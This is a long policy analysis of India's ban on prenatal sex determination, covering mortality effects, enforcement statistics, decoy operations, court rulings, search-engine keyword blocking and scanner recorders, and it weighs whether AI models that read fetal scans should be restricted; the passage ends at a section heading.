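Dasgupta and Sharma describe this as a rise of 10 to 18% in girls' mortality relative to boys'. The percentages express the change as a share of the average death rate and do not mean that girls had become more likely to die than their brothers. But among second and later children, where families are more likely to select for sex, girls' survival advantage in the first year almost disappeared. These girls also fell behind their brothers by about 0.17 standard deviations in height for age and 0.16 in weight for age, and their mothers breastfed them for about 1% less time.

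Tetanus vaccinations also fell for girls relative to boys, which is puzzling because the paper at one point describes these as injections given to the mother. If she had them during pregnancy, families could have favoured boys only if they knew the sex of the fetus, which the ban was supposed to prevent. Some families may have found out illegally and continued the pregnancy anyway, or the effect, which is under 2%, may be due to chance.

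The bans also affected boys. Couples whose first child was a girl became more likely to have another baby in any given year and had their children closer together, so more children shared the same food and attention. Among second and later children in these families, deaths in the first month rose by about 15% relative to families with a firstborn son, and deaths before age five rose by about 11%.

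Nandi's earlier study, which used a different survey and covered a shorter period, found no increase in girls' infant deaths in its main analysis and a very small increase when it compared siblings. But evidence from places where sex selection became easier supports Dasgupta and Sharma. Anukriti and colleagues found that as ultrasound spread in India, the gaps between boys and girls in breastfeeding and vaccination shrank. In Taiwan, after abortion became legal in 1985, fewer girls were born and excess deaths among young girls may have fallen by 20%. A study in China, however, found that ultrasound made no significant difference to breastfeeding or vaccination.

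These deaths do not cancel the gain in births that Nandi and Deolalikar estimated. They used census data, which count only living children, so their figure of 14 to 26 additional girls per 1,000 boys already accounts for any extra deaths. The deaths are still a serious harm, and a technical block that stopped AI models from telling couples the sex of a fetus would presumably lead to such deaths too, if it worked.

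Mothers went through more pregnancies at shorter intervals, but Dasgupta and Sharma did not measure the effect on the women's health. They report that bans on sex-selective abortion have made it harder for women to get a safe abortion for other reasons, and raise the concern that some women turn to riskier methods when no formal provider will help. Evidence on how often this happens is much weaker than the evidence on children.

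The Act also harmed patients with no connection to pregnancy, because its registration rules cover every ultrasound machine. In 2016 Tabaie surveyed one senior anaesthetist at each of eight teaching hospitals in Punjab. Only two of the departments had staff certified to use ultrasound, and only three had a machine in the operating theatres, although anaesthetists elsewhere routinely use ultrasound to guide needles. One anaesthetist reported waiting nearly two years for a machine because of the paperwork. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but a broad block on AI models would create the same problem for radiologists.

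### Persuasion in Haryana

If unwanted daughters fare badly, a policy that made parents want them would do better than a ban alone. A small comparison is possible in Haryana, which has had some of the most distorted sex ratios in India. The districts of Kurukshetra and Sonipat both had extremely low ratios of girls to boys in 2001. Over the next ten years, the ratio improved somewhat in Kurukshetra and did not change in Sonipat.

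Jejeebhoy and colleagues surveyed 1,101 mothers across the two districts and interviewed health workers and officials. In Sonipat, 23% of the women said that they or someone they knew had been told the sex of a fetus, compared with 16% in Kurukshetra. Enforcement looked similar in both districts, where 41 to 42% of women had heard of a doctor being prosecuted or a clinic closed, and 21 to 26% had heard of raids. Outreach differed more. In Kurukshetra, 31% had received advice from a local health worker and 20% had heard a religious leader speak against sex selection, compared with 23% and 14% in Sonipat. Officials in Kurukshetra also held weekly village meetings and had students take oaths against the practice.

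The researchers concluded that outreach was essential but called their findings "by no means conclusive". They compared only two districts, so any other difference between the two could explain the results. Some interviewees mentioned that Sonipat is closer to Delhi, where they thought tests were easier to get. What women have heard about raids is also a poor measure of how much doctors fear being raided.

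Kurukshetra's later figures show the risk of reading much into one district. The Tribune's *Sex ratio at birth sees gradual improvement in Kurukshetra* gives a sex ratio at birth of 938 in 2020, 893 in 2022 and 913 in 2024, and local officials attribute the latest rise to checks and raids. In a district with, say, 15,000 births a year, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 15 points.

A national campaign, Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("Save Girls, Educate Girls"), began in 100 districts in 2015. It combined broadcasts and community events with stricter enforcement of the Act. Dasgupta and Sharma found that newborn deaths fell in families with a firstborn girl and that mothers breastfed later-born daughters for longer, but that the share of girls among births did not change. They had at most 18 months of data after the launch, and most of their other estimates were too imprecise to distinguish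 from zero. Because the campaign also tightened enforcement, we cannot attribute its benefits to persuasion alone.

### China and South Korea

Chen, Li and Meng used the same kind of comparison to study the arrival of ultrasound in China. Counties acquired their first machines at different times during the 1980s, so they could see whether births in each county changed when its machine arrived. They attributed roughly 40 to 50% of the rise in China's sex imbalance at birth to local access to ultrasound. This is the strongest evidence that access matters. Demand for sons already existed, and many couples acted on it once a nearby machine made that possible.

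China also shows that controlling the people who run the machines may not be enough. According to work by Guo and colleagues, cited by Dasgupta and Sharma, punishing providers had little effect on child sex ratios there, while close monitoring of women expecting a second child did more to prevent sex-selective abortion. The Chinese state could monitor women this closely because it reached into small communities and already policed family size, and few people would want another country to copy it.

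South Korea is the best-known example of a skewed sex ratio at birth recovering. The country banned doctors from disclosing fetal sex in 1987, yet the ratio fell to about 858 girls per 1,000 boys in 1990 and was still below 880 in the mid-1990s. The ratio then rose steadily to about 940 by 2007, close to normal.

There is a reasonable case that enforcement helped lower Korea's sex ratio at birth. The government toughened the penalties for doctors in the 1990s, shortly before the ratio began to fall, and Park and Cho argued as early as 1995 that the restrictions were working. Korea also had a much smaller population than India and a better regulated health sector, which made enforcement easier. Abortion was illegal in Korea with few exceptions, so a couple who learned the sex of a fetus still had to find a second doctor willing to break the law. In India abortion is legal on several grounds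 and usually happens outside the clinic that did the scan, so it is difficult to prove why a woman had one.

But falling son preference explains more of the pattern. The sex ratio at birth worsened for years while the ban was in force, and the lasting recovery came as fewer women said in surveys that they had to have a son. Chung and Das Gupta attributed nearly three-quarters of the decline in son preference between 1991 and 2003 to changing norms across Korean society, and the rest to growth in the urban and educated population.

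The later loosening of the law supports the same conclusion. In 2008 South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that a complete ban went too far, and Parliament then allowed disclosure after 32 weeks of pregnancy. That was a weak test, because abortion so late is difficult. Abortion stopped being a crime in 2021, and the sex ratio at birth stayed normal. In February 2024 the Court struck down the remaining ban, reasoning that son preference had faded and that parents had a right to the information. Enforcement may have made the ratio recover some years earlier, but it does not explain why the ratio stayed normal afterwards. The ban took effect across the whole country at once, so no region can serve as a comparison, as Maharashtra did in India by adopting a ban early, to separate the effect of enforcement from that of fading son preference.

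### India's ratio now, and what births cannot reveal about AI

India's latest official figure is 933 girls per 1,000 boys among births registered in 2024, according to Outlook India's *India Registered Over 2.5 Crore Births In 2024* (2026). If the natural ratio is 950, there were about 220,000 fewer girls than expected among that year's 25.5 million registered births.

The trend is less certain. IndiaSpend's *Haryana’s Sex Ratio No Longer India’s Worst* reported 909 for 2011 and 877 for 2016 in the same series. The 56-point rise from 2016 to 2024 is suspiciously fast, and some of the apparent improvement may come from more complete records. With 99.1% of births now registered, the 2024 figure is probably more reliable than the older ones.

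These studies help estimate only one of the unknowns in calculating how many couples would switch to an AI model, namely *b*, the share of couples that the present law stops, and even *b* remains uncertain. The lowest national estimate implies that without the Act, the average ratio in villages outside Maharashtra would have been about 932 in 2001 instead of 946. If the natural ratio among young children is 950, the Act had removed about three-quarters of the shortfall. If it is 970, the top of the range that Nandi and Deolalikar give, the Act had removed little more than a third. Both figures describe the 1990s, when there were fewer scanners and weaker controls on them.

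We can't tell from the births of the 1990s how many couples would consult a model or trust its answer. The closest evidence is from Chen, Li and Meng, who measured what happened when a new way of learning the sex arrived. But an ultrasound machine came with a trained operator, whom the state could find, and it gave couples information they could not get before. A model would give Indian couples another way to read an image that a clinic still has to produce.

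A similar study of AI probably won't be possible either. Ultrasound reached Chinese counties one at a time, whereas a new model becomes available in every Indian district on the same day. Researchers could check whether sex ratios fell more where more people own smartphones, but those districts also tend to be richer and have smaller families, and both are linked to sex selection.

The effect might also be too small to detect. In the invented example of 100,000 couples, models would allow at most 15,000 more sex determinations a year, about half of which would reveal a girl. If all those pregnancies ended in abortion, the national sex ratio at birth would fall by about 0.6 points. The government published the 2024 figure in July 2026, so at that pace the 2026 figure will not appear until 2028.

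## Enforcement records and undercover operations

Court records cover doctors prosecuted for breaking the ban, and undercover operations give some idea of how doctors who break it without being prosecuted work. Birth statistics cannot be used to identify doctors in either group.

### Cases and convictions

The 2021–22 report of a parliamentary committee on the empowerment of women lists 3,158 court cases and 617 convictions under the PCPNDT Act over 25 years. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2022) sent these figures to every state government. The 3,158 cases are probably only those that were still open, so the figures are not a sound basis for concluding that about one case in five led to a conviction. *Just 617 convictions in 25 yrs under PNDT Act* (Pandit, 2021) describes the cases as "ongoing" in December 2020, and a health minister's earlier answer to the Rajya Sabha (2020) fits that reading.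 The minister said that the authorities had filed 4,641 cases by March 2020, of which 3,107 were pending and 1,534 were finished. There had been 607 convictions, or about 40 for every 100 finished cases.

The courts are therefore slower but less lenient than the usual figures suggest. Two-thirds of all cases ever filed were still pending. The government's explanations for failed prosecutions included a lack of witnesses, weak evidence and out-of-court settlements (Savita, 2017, *PCPNDT Act Implementation Poor in Several States, says Govt Report*).

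The pace of enforcement has varied. Medical Dialogues gives official totals of 3,986 cases and 449 convictions up to December 2017, so over the next 27 months the authorities filed about 290 cases and won about 70 convictions a year. State figures in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* (2024), a reply to members of parliament, add up to 615 cases and 82 convictions over roughly three years, or about 205 cases and at most 27 convictions a year. The pandemic may explain part of the decline.

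Fifteen of the 36 states and territories in that reply had no cases, and Pandit counted 18 such places in the earlier data. Some of these places may have little to prosecute. Arunachal Pradesh, Meghalaya and Mizoram all had at least 970 girls per 1,000 boys aged 0 to 6 in 2011. That explanation does not work for Chandigarh, with 880, or Himachal Pradesh, with 909. Rajasthan had the most cases, 158, but only three convictions.

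Few cases concern the act at the centre of the ban. Indian authorities registered 184 cases of communicating the sex of a fetus from 2023 to 2025, according to *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases* (Kshatriya, 2026). That is about 61 cases a year in a country that registers some 25 million births annually. Gujarat had four of these cases in 2023, 19 in 2024 and five in 2025. The jump in 2024 is more likely to reflect a burst of enforcement than a sudden rise in disclosures by doctors.

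These figures do not measure how many illegal tests go undetected. *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India* (Mishra and Jain, 2026), an investigation for the news site SciDev.Net, quotes the activist Sumathi BG, who believes that the registered cases are "not even one per cent of what's happening". She may be right, but nobody has counted the unregistered cases. Court files also leave out doctors who refused a request because they feared prosecution. A state could have no cases because its doctors obey the law or because its officials do not enforce it.

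Inspections are also inconclusive, because inspectors can check scanners and registers but not private conversations. Medical Dialogues' *Anupriya Patel, MOS, Health on PC-PNDT act* reproduces a ministerial reply that lists 297,651 inspections, nearly half of them in Maharashtra, when the country had 386 convictions.

### Decoys, brokers and second-hand scanners

Officials and campaigners try to overcome this problem with decoy operations, in which a pregnant woman asks for an illegal test so that the authorities can catch the provider. Mishra and Jain describe one from 2023 in Jhunjhunu, a desert district of Rajasthan. An agent approached a woman they call Manisha, who already had a daughter and was two and a half months pregnant. The agent agreed a price of 10,000 rupees (about $120) with her husband. The agent's group took her into the desert, where a radiologist scanned her in the back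 of a van, told her the fetus was a girl and offered to abort it on the spot. The police then arrested the radiologist and his accomplices.

The radiologist may well have invented the answer. Ultrasound is unreliable for determining sex before about the twelfth week, and Manisha was about eleven weeks pregnant when the agent approached her. Rajan Chaudhary, whose organisation helped run the operation, also said the machine did not fully work. Other agents show families a recorded video of somebody else's fetus on a laptop. Some couples evidently pay for answers they cannot check, so an AI model might attract them without being very accurate. A poor model could still lead to abortions, including those of boys it misidentified as girls.

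Some doctors in registered clinics have adapted to the Act by giving the result in code. A woman in Uttar Pradesh, whose family had paid 25,000 rupees, learned the sex of her fetus from the colour of the pen her doctor used for her report. An inspector could read all of that clinic's records and find nothing wrong. Other providers use brokers to find clients and bring them to a portable scanner in a car, a farm building or a private house. The operators can leave the site within hours.

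The trade in used equipment makes this easier. According to Chaudhary, refurbished scanners cost 60 to 70% less than new ones, and buyers can get them with little checking of the licence the law requires. Prices start at about 200,000 rupees, which 20 tests at Manisha's price would cover. The radiologist in her case owned a registered ultrasound centre in Jaipur and used a second-hand machine for the illegal work. In Karnataka's Mandya district, police broke up one network in 2023, and another appeared within months. Police could not find out where the scanner had come from. The parliamentary committee wanted every ultrasound machine registered. It found that many states still had no online system for registrations and records, according to Deccan Herald's *States yet to fully enact 1994 Act banning foetus sex determination*.

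Sabu George, one of the petitioners who took the government to the Supreme Court over the Act, told Mishra and Jain that couples often go to another state to avoid detection. He considers Maharashtra one of the stricter states on scanner sales, and Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Rajasthan less strict. But a case from October 2026 suggests that people also cross into Maharashtra for tests.

According to Nair's report *Karnataka*, for The News Minute, health officials in Karnataka's Bagalkot district saw a Facebook video that seemed to show someone carrying abortion equipment and pills outside a woman's house. They knew the woman from two earlier cases of alleged illegal medical practice. When they questioned her on 5 October, she said pregnant women from Karnataka were going to a village in Maharashtra for scans and that she had taken some of them there herself.

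Three officials went with her to the village, about 120 km from Bagalkot. One posed as a pregnant woman, and the other two as her mother and sister-in-law. A contact there told them that the scans took place at a farmhouse. His mother allegedly asked for payment and sent them to a house in a second village, where the officials found people preparing a portable ultrasound machine and seized the machine. Because the "patient" was pretending to be pregnant, the officials caught the group preparing a scan but not disclosing a result, which may make the prosecution harder.

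If AI models could read scans, clinics could still control which images they release, but these cases show that a broker with an unregistered scanner can release any image. The broker still needs someone who can interpret the image, or pretend to. In Jhunjhunu that was a radiologist, who risked losing a licence. With a capable model, someone with much less training might be able to do the job, if they could hold the probe well enough to get a usable image. The law would then depend more on controlling scanners, which the authorities already find difficult.

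Decoy operations give detailed evidence about the providers they catch, but not about the average clinic, because officials and campaigners choose targets they already suspect. If they sent decoys to clinics picked at random, the share that refused would directly estimate *p*, the proportion of clinics that obey the law. That would need many pregnant volunteers. Testing a hosted AI model would be far easier, since an inspector could submit the same scan a thousand times with different wording and keep every answer.

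Several women who had helped with decoy operations told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused still phoned them years later, offering bribes and pressing them to withdraw their complaints or help the accused get bail. Manisha gets these calls too. In July 2026 Maharashtra's health minister, Prakash Abitkar, said that the state had raised its reward for a successful decoy operation from 10,000 to 100,000 rupees (IANS's *Maha govt forms task force for strict implementation of PC-PNDT Act* (2026)). A state task force in Pune will monitor enforcement.

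The old reward was no more than the price of a cheap illegal test, and the new one may persuade more women to accept the risk. The new reward also lets defence lawyers argue that the main witness had a financial reason to accuse the doctor. Recordings and marked banknotes would help to answer that argument. A reward does less to address the years of pressure before a trial, and Devendra Kumar Dhama, another campaigner, wants whistleblowers protected from that pressure.

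### Does an illegal test pay?

The maximum fine for a doctor's first offence is 10,000 rupees, the same amount Manisha's husband agreed to pay. Lawyer Varsha Deshpande, who has exposed many illegal providers, says prices range from about 5,000 rupees in poor rural areas to 200,000 in cities. Even if a court convicted a doctor after every test, the fine would often be no more than the doctor had charged.

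Suppose a doctor earns a fee *F* from an illegal test, has a probability *q* of being convicted, and would lose *L* in total if convicted, counting the fine, prison and damage to their career. The doctor has a financial reason to refuse only if the expected loss, *q* × *L*, is greater than *F*.

We can estimate *q* by dividing convictions per year by illegal tests per year. The table uses 70 convictions per year, the rate between the end of 2017 and March 2020, and a fee of 10,000 rupees. The numbers of tests are assumptions. The largest is roughly the number needed to explain the about 220,000 girls missing from the births registered in 2024, if half the tests revealed a girl and all those pregnancies ended in abortion.

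| Illegal tests a year (assumed) | Chance of conviction per test | Average fine per test | Total loss from a conviction at which the test stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 in 700 | 14 rupees | 7 million rupees |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 7 rupees | 14 million rupees |
| 400,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 2 rupees | 57 million rupees |

The fine is trivial in every row, so any deterrence has to come from prison and the loss of the doctor's licence. Assume also that a doctor earns 2 million rupees a year from lawful work. Five years off the medical register would then cost 10 million rupees, enough to make the test not worth the risk in the top row. In the middle row, that loss would deter the doctor only if they also valued avoiding the disgrace and up to three years in prison at 4 million rupees or more, as many people surely would. In the bottom row, they would have to value avoiding them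 at about 47 million.

But many convicted people keep their licences. The Asian Centre for Human Rights (2017) found that by March 2017 there had been 416 convictions, but medical councils had suspended or cancelled only 114 licences, and it concluded that 302 medical professionals had escaped this penalty. That figure is probably too high, since some of those convicted may have been clinic owners or employees who were not doctors. However, the Act provides for suspension as soon as a court frames charges, so the councils should have acted in many pending cases as well. According to Pandit, the number of suspensions and cancellations had reached only 145 by December 2020. If about one in four convicted doctors loses their licence, the average cost of that penalty falls from 10 million rupees to under 3 million, which is no longer enough to deter by itself in any row of the table.

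The calculation is rough, and its errors go both ways. It counts every conviction as punishment for an illegal test, but many were for paperwork offences, so the real chance of punishment for telling a couple the sex of the fetus is lower. On the other hand, brokers take part of the fee, and an accused doctor may lose the scanner and the clinic's registration for months or years even without a conviction. The authorities filed about four cases for every conviction in the period used here.

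More convictions would deter offenders much more than larger fines would. Doubling the number of convictions halves every figure in the last column of the table, while raising the fine tenfold adds only 90,000 rupees to a loss that has to reach several million. This agrees with Huang's argument that catching more wrongdoers can do more than punishing a few severely.

### Who may investigate

The Supreme Court made it easier in 2026 to prosecute doctors over their records, but harder for the police to bring a case. In February it ruled against Dr Naresh Kumar Garg. Police in Gurugram had opened a case in September 2015. Six weeks later they told the trial court that they had no incriminating material against him, and the court discharged him the same day (Supreme Court of India, *Naresh Kumar Garg vs. The State Of Haryana*). The health authorities then prepared a separate complaint. The Supreme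 Court held that the discharge did not affect this second case. It also held that a doctor who fails to keep the required records commits an offence even if nobody proves sex determination, and called poor records a "springboard" for female feticide (LiveLaw, *Dr Naresh Kumar Garg v State of Haryana* (2026)).

The June decision on the blanks in Dr. Ramesh's forms followed the same approach. The dates in the Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Ramesh versus State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2026) also show how slowly such cases move. Officials suspended his centre and seized the scanner in March 2016, and a magistrate agreed to hear the case that June. Ramesh argued that the official who brought the case had no authority to do so and that the hospital's staff were responsible for keeping the records. It took ten years to establish that the trial could go ahead, and in the meantime he got back the scanner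 and his registration.

The August decision also began with a decoy operation. The district magistrate of Bulandshahr in Uttar Pradesh, who was the local Appropriate Authority, received a tip about illegal tests and sent a revenue official to investigate. A raid on a hospital followed, and the police filed charges. The Allahabad High Court threw out the charges but asked the Supreme Court to settle whether the police could investigate such offences. High Courts had disagreed on this for years. The Supreme Court's *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another* (2026) lists nine rulings in favour of police investigation and nine against.

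The Supreme Court decided against police investigation of offences under the Act. A court cannot take up a case under the Act on the basis of a police charge sheet, so the judges reasoned that a police investigation would serve no purpose. The Appropriate Authority must therefore investigate, and the police should help only when it needs them. Choudhury's *Police cannot investigate sex determination offences under PCPNDT Act* quotes the Court's instruction that recourse to the police "be avoided as far as possible". Business Standard noted that the police may still pursue separate crimes under the general criminal law. These would presumably include illegal abortion.

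This division is defensible because health officials can read a scan record, and the rule protects doctors from police officers who might threaten arrest to extort money. But the Madras High Court had earlier pointed out that the Act gives the Appropriate Authority no power of arrest. The authority now has to bring in the police at the right moment, as the operation in Jhunjhunu required, without letting them run the case. Tracing brokers, online sellers and scanners across state borders is also closer to police work than to medicine, and so is examining a phone to find out whether someone used an AI model to read a scan.

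The ruling also endangers older prosecutions. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court applied it to the case of a dealer accused of selling MRI and other medical machines without registration (*Naresh Kumar Gupta & Anr vs State Nct Of Delhi And Anr*, 2026). The police had opened the case in 2017, and a magistrate took it up in 2022 based on their charge sheet. The Appropriate Authority did not file a complaint until 2024, and the magistrate's court then continued the existing proceedings. The High Court accepted the dealer's argument that this was unlawful.

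In November the Supreme Court closed the 2006 petition on implementation, ending a case that campaigners had used for twenty years to press governments to enforce the Act. The order did not change who may investigate.

### Paperwork, delays and rural patients

Doctors object that the Act punishes clerical mistakes more often than sex determination. NATHEALTH, an association of private healthcare companies, reported in *Digital Governance System for Ultrasound Devices* (2024) that 68% of cases were for failing to maintain records and 15% were for telling someone the sex of a fetus. It estimated that official approvals for ultrasound equipment take 90 to 720 days. Renewing a registration took one to two years in most of the states it studied. Gujarat and Karnataka had banned the sale of portable scanners, although the central rules allow it.

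NATHEALTH has an interest in looser rules. In its report, it thanks managers from GE Healthcare and BPL Medical Technologies, which sell medical equipment. It also describes the 68% as "only" clerical errors, which the figure cannot establish because some of those doctors may have left gaps to hide an illegal test. But people with nothing to sell make the same basic complaint.

Phutke, Laux and colleagues (2018), who wrote *Ultrasound in rural India*, were doctors with experience of a rural health programme in Chhattisgarh. They explained that radiologists could then use ultrasound with only their degree, while obstetricians needed a six-month course. Radiologists mostly worked in cities, and rural obstetricians could rarely leave their patients for that long, so many rural clinics could not legally keep a scanner. They said it would be "remarkable" to find one in a primary health centre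 in their area, where a doctor could have used it to find a blood clot in a leg or check for internal bleeding after an accident. Patients instead had to travel to a city and pay for a scan, which the doctors compared to a "poverty tax".

They admit that nobody has studied the size of this burden extensively, and a shortage of doctors and money would keep scanners out of many villages anyway. Still, the rule is badly targeted in their own state, Chhattisgarh. The state had 969 girls per 1,000 boys aged 0 to 6 in 2011, about as balanced as anywhere in India, and it registered no cases under the Act in the three years to early 2024. Its patients bear the burden of preventing a practice that seems uncommon there.

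When Maharashtra considered using its organised crime law against repeat offenders, a local doctors' body protested that some cases involve only lapses in documentation. Activists argue that violations are systematic and that the paperwork is often the only evidence of them. Sumathi BG blamed a "complete lack of medical ethics" among doctors and nurses and wanted the national medical regulator to take the problem more seriously. The Supreme Court has largely accepted the activists' argument about records. If blanks on a form carried no serious penalty, a doctor who told couples the sex of the fetus could leave out whatever might look suspicious, such as two living daughters and no medical reason for the scan.

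That is a good reason to require complete records, but a weaker reason to treat every gap as a serious crime. A stricter reading of Form F would not have caught the offenders in the undercover cases, since the doctor with the coloured pens could complete the form correctly and a radiologist working from a van could skip it. The rule probably catches careless doctors more easily than dishonest ones. Small fines for isolated gaps, with criminal charges reserved for patterns that suggest concealment, would leave officials more time for decoy operations.

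Phutke and colleagues suggest shortening training courses and letting radiologists register extra machines at rural clinics they supervise remotely. Tamil Nadu had already trained more than 250 medical officers in basic obstetric ultrasound and connected its primary health centres to specialists in Chennai. Eye doctors are exempt from the Act, probably because their probes cannot show the sex of a fetus. A restriction on AI models could be similarly narrow, covering fetal scans but not images of eyes, hearts or blood vessels.

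## Technical blocks already tried in search engines, scanners and laboratories

Inspectors and decoys can catch a doctor only after the doctor has broken the law, so Indian courts, officials and engineers have also tried to make the equipment itself prevent disclosure of the fetus's sex. China has tried to stop couples from sending blood to laboratories where its ban doesn't apply.

A system can keep the sex of a fetus from a couple in two ways. It can hide the answer but keep the underlying data, as a scanner would by covering part of the image with a black square. It can also delete the data before anyone analyses them, as a laboratory would. Almost all attempts so far have hidden the answer but kept the data.

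### Forty-two search terms

Sabu George went back to the Supreme Court in 2008 because search engines were showing advertisements for sex determination, which section 22 of the PCPNDT Act forbids. He wanted the government to block the offending websites, and wanted Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to stop promoting sex selection.

The Court began with a narrow order in January 2015. It told the three companies not to carry or sponsor advertisements that broke section 22, and to withdraw any already up, according to Supreme Court Cases' *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India & Ors*. Two months later George's lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, gave the judges a compilation of advertisements allegedly still appearing.

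The government argued that the companies could filter by keyword, since they controlled their own algorithms. In September 2016 it gave the Court a "proposed list of words". Anyone in India who searched for one of them would see a warning and no results. The Court called this "auto block" and told the companies to develop their own procedure for it. The Supreme Court of India's order of 16 February 2017, *Sabu Mathew George Versus Union of India & Ors* (2017), reproduces the full list.

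Most of the 42 terms are narrow, such as "prenatal sex determination kits" and "sex determination using scanner", but they also include "gender test" and "prenatal diagnostic". If a search engine blocked every query containing "prenatal diagnostic", a pregnant woman could not look up prenatal diagnostic tests for Down's syndrome, and a doctor who typed in the name of the PCPNDT Act might not find the law. All the terms are in English, so a literal filter would miss the same questions in Hindi or Punjabi.

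The companies said they would block other wordings too, but only once someone had pointed them out. The Court said they had to look for such material themselves. In November 2016 it ordered the government to set up a "nodal agency", an office in the health ministry that takes complaints from the public and passes them to the search engine, which has 36 hours to delete the material. In February 2017 the Court told each company to appoint an in-house body of experts to find and delete offending words.

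Google objected in an affidavit that people can find plenty of information about murder, rape and prostitution, although these are illegal or immoral. It argued that a ban on an activity does not stop people from learning about it, and that the constitutional right to free expression includes a right to know. The government's lawyer replied that this argument itself violated section 22. Google's lawyer then told the judges that the company did not intend to disobey any Indian law and promised a clarification.

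The companies read section 22 as a ban on advertising, while the government thought it covered any message that leads to sex determination or selection. The wording partly supports the government's reading, because the Act counts a "notice, circular, label, wrapper or any other document" as an advertisement. Taken literally, though, that reading could cover a medical article that explains how ultrasound reveals sex. Four days after the February order, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, published its *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017), which said that the Court was undermining free expression online. WILMap's *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, an entry in a Stanford database of internet law, warns that auto-block could catch legitimate information.

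In April 2017 Parikh showed the Court that a search for "Medical Tourism In India" led to a page about sex determination. The companies answered that the search words were harmless and that a blogger had written the offending words. The Court said that people could search for medical tourism as long as the content they found did not defeat section 22, and that its orders did not otherwise limit anyone's right to information. This moved the emphasis from blocking searches to removing pages. Lawful searches are less likely to be blocked under that approach, but someone has to find the pages first.

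The Supreme Court of India closed *Dr. Sabu Mathew George Versus Union of India and others* in December 2017. Parikh told the judges that the nodal agency had not stopped the offending material. He cited Google's statement that it had rejected over 428 million advertisements in 2014, most of them through its own systems rather than because of complaints, including over seven million from pharmacies without the proper accreditation. The companies replied that people who write web pages can keep changing the wording.

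Both arguments have some merit. Google's systems analyse the advertisements that customers submit and often reject them before anyone has seen them, but Google does not approve the other web pages that its search engine finds. Like the search companies, an AI developer has to recognise forbidden requests in wording that nobody has listed.

The judges told the companies, the government and Parikh to meet within six weeks and find a solution. They said they had no opinion on what it should be, and left George free to file a new petition. The judgment contains no count of blocked searches or deleted pages, so it does not show whether the earlier orders had worked. A fair and simple test would be to run the same few hundred searches each month, in several Indian languages, and count both the illegal offers that appear and the lawful pages that are missing.

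The government's later answers to parliament do not include such figures either. In November 2024 a member asked what the government was doing about social media videos that promote gender prediction. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Gender Prediction on Social Media Platform* (2024) lists the penalties in section 22, the nodal agency, public notices about the agency, and the experts appointed by the search engines. It does not give the number of complaints or videos removed. The experts also work for search engines, although the question was about social media.

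### A recorder on every scanner

Kolhapur, a district of Maharashtra, tried a different approach under its chief administrator, Laxmikant Deshmukh. The district's 250 ultrasound centres were scanning more than 12,000 pregnant women a month. Officials could not read that many copies of Form F, and they found that some doctors left scans out of the records or entered false details. A doctor might record an aborted fetus as less than 12 weeks old so that the report did not have to mention its sex.

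Deshmukh told clinics to submit the form online within 24 hours and to attach a recorder called the Silent Observer to each scanner. The device saved a video of every scan, which officials could compare with the form if they suspected an illegal abortion. All 250 centres installed the device at their own expense. Each one cost 28,500 rupees, according to Down To Earth's *States turn to dubious technology for saving girl child*.

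The recorder helps the supervising official check the doctor's work afterwards. It hides nothing from the doctor or the couple, so it cannot replace the doctor as gatekeeper.

Radiologists challenged the scheme in court. They believed it gave the collector, the chief administrator, "observatory access" to all scanned images, as quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Indian radiologists act on sex-selective abortions* (2011). They argued that patients had not agreed to this and that nothing in the Act authorised it. The Bombay High Court found in *Imaging Association vs Union Of India* (2011) that the radiologists had misunderstood the device. It had no internet connection, and the videos stayed in a sealed box at the clinic. An official could view them only there, with the collector's authorisation and password, and with the clinic's doctor and an outside expert present. The Act already required clinics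 to keep scan images for two years and show them to inspectors. The Court dismissed the case but limited access to senior officials and doctors.

Deshmukh's lawyer also told the judges that the district's sex ratio had risen from 839 girls per 1,000 boys in May 2010 to 876 in January 2011. The judges called this a "heart warming eye opener", but it is poor evidence that the recorders worked. DNA, a Mumbai newspaper, reported that the clinics attached them in May and June 2010, so most babies born in those eight months were past the usual stage for sex determination before the devices could have had much effect. DNA also gives 839 as the district's child sex ratio in the 2001 census, so the lawyer may have compared an old figure for young children with a new one for births.

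A UN Population Fund report cited by Down To Earth found that the change in Kolhapur's child sex ratio was "not significant". Only 10% of the doctors its team interviewed said that officials had ever copied images from their recorders, and those doctors said it had happened only once. The district told the newspaper DNA that it downloaded data from 10 to 15 devices a month. At that rate, officials would reach each of the 250 centres about once every two years.

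The number of scans on record did go up:

| Month | Forms F submitted in Kolhapur district |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | 9,902 |
| June 2010 | 11,908 |
| May 2011 | 15,597 |

This is a rise of 58%, and many of the extra forms may record scans that clinics would once have hidden. But about a third of the rise came before all the recorders were installed. Another likely cause was the online form, for which the district had launched a website in October 2009. More women may also have been having scans.

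Varsha Deshpande, the lawyer who exposes illegal providers, pointed out that a doctor could unplug the recorder and that it did not fit portable scanners. She told Down To Earth that nineteen months after the launch, the authorities had not charged any doctor in the district with disclosing the sex of a fetus.

The manufacturer, Magnum Opus, answered the first complaint with a new version, the Active Tracker. It starts automatically with the scanner, reports its location and sends a text message if anyone tampers with it. Scroll.in found it in use in parts of nine states, and in the Jhansi district of Uttar Pradesh officials could follow the trackers from a control room. This is much closer to what the radiologists feared in 2011. The Bombay judges approved the earlier recorder largely because its images never left the clinic, so their reasoning may not cover the new one.

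The extra access did not help much in Hapur, another district of Uttar Pradesh. Its chief medical officer said sex determination there was now "zero", but his staff were not looking at the recordings and expected the devices to frighten doctors anyway. A colleague thought the district's sex ratio was still falling because women were going to neighbouring districts for tests. A doctor can also say "it's a girl" while the tracker is running. A picture of the genitals does not prove much either, because a doctor has to point the probe near them to measure the thigh bone when checking growth.

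In 2011 the central government described the Silent Observer as an innovative strategy that districts were free to use. In August 2016 the health ministry and a group of experts reviewed the Active Tracker. They concluded that there was too little evidence that it had improved sex ratios or helped identify offenders, and that its data created more work for officials.

### Covering part of the picture

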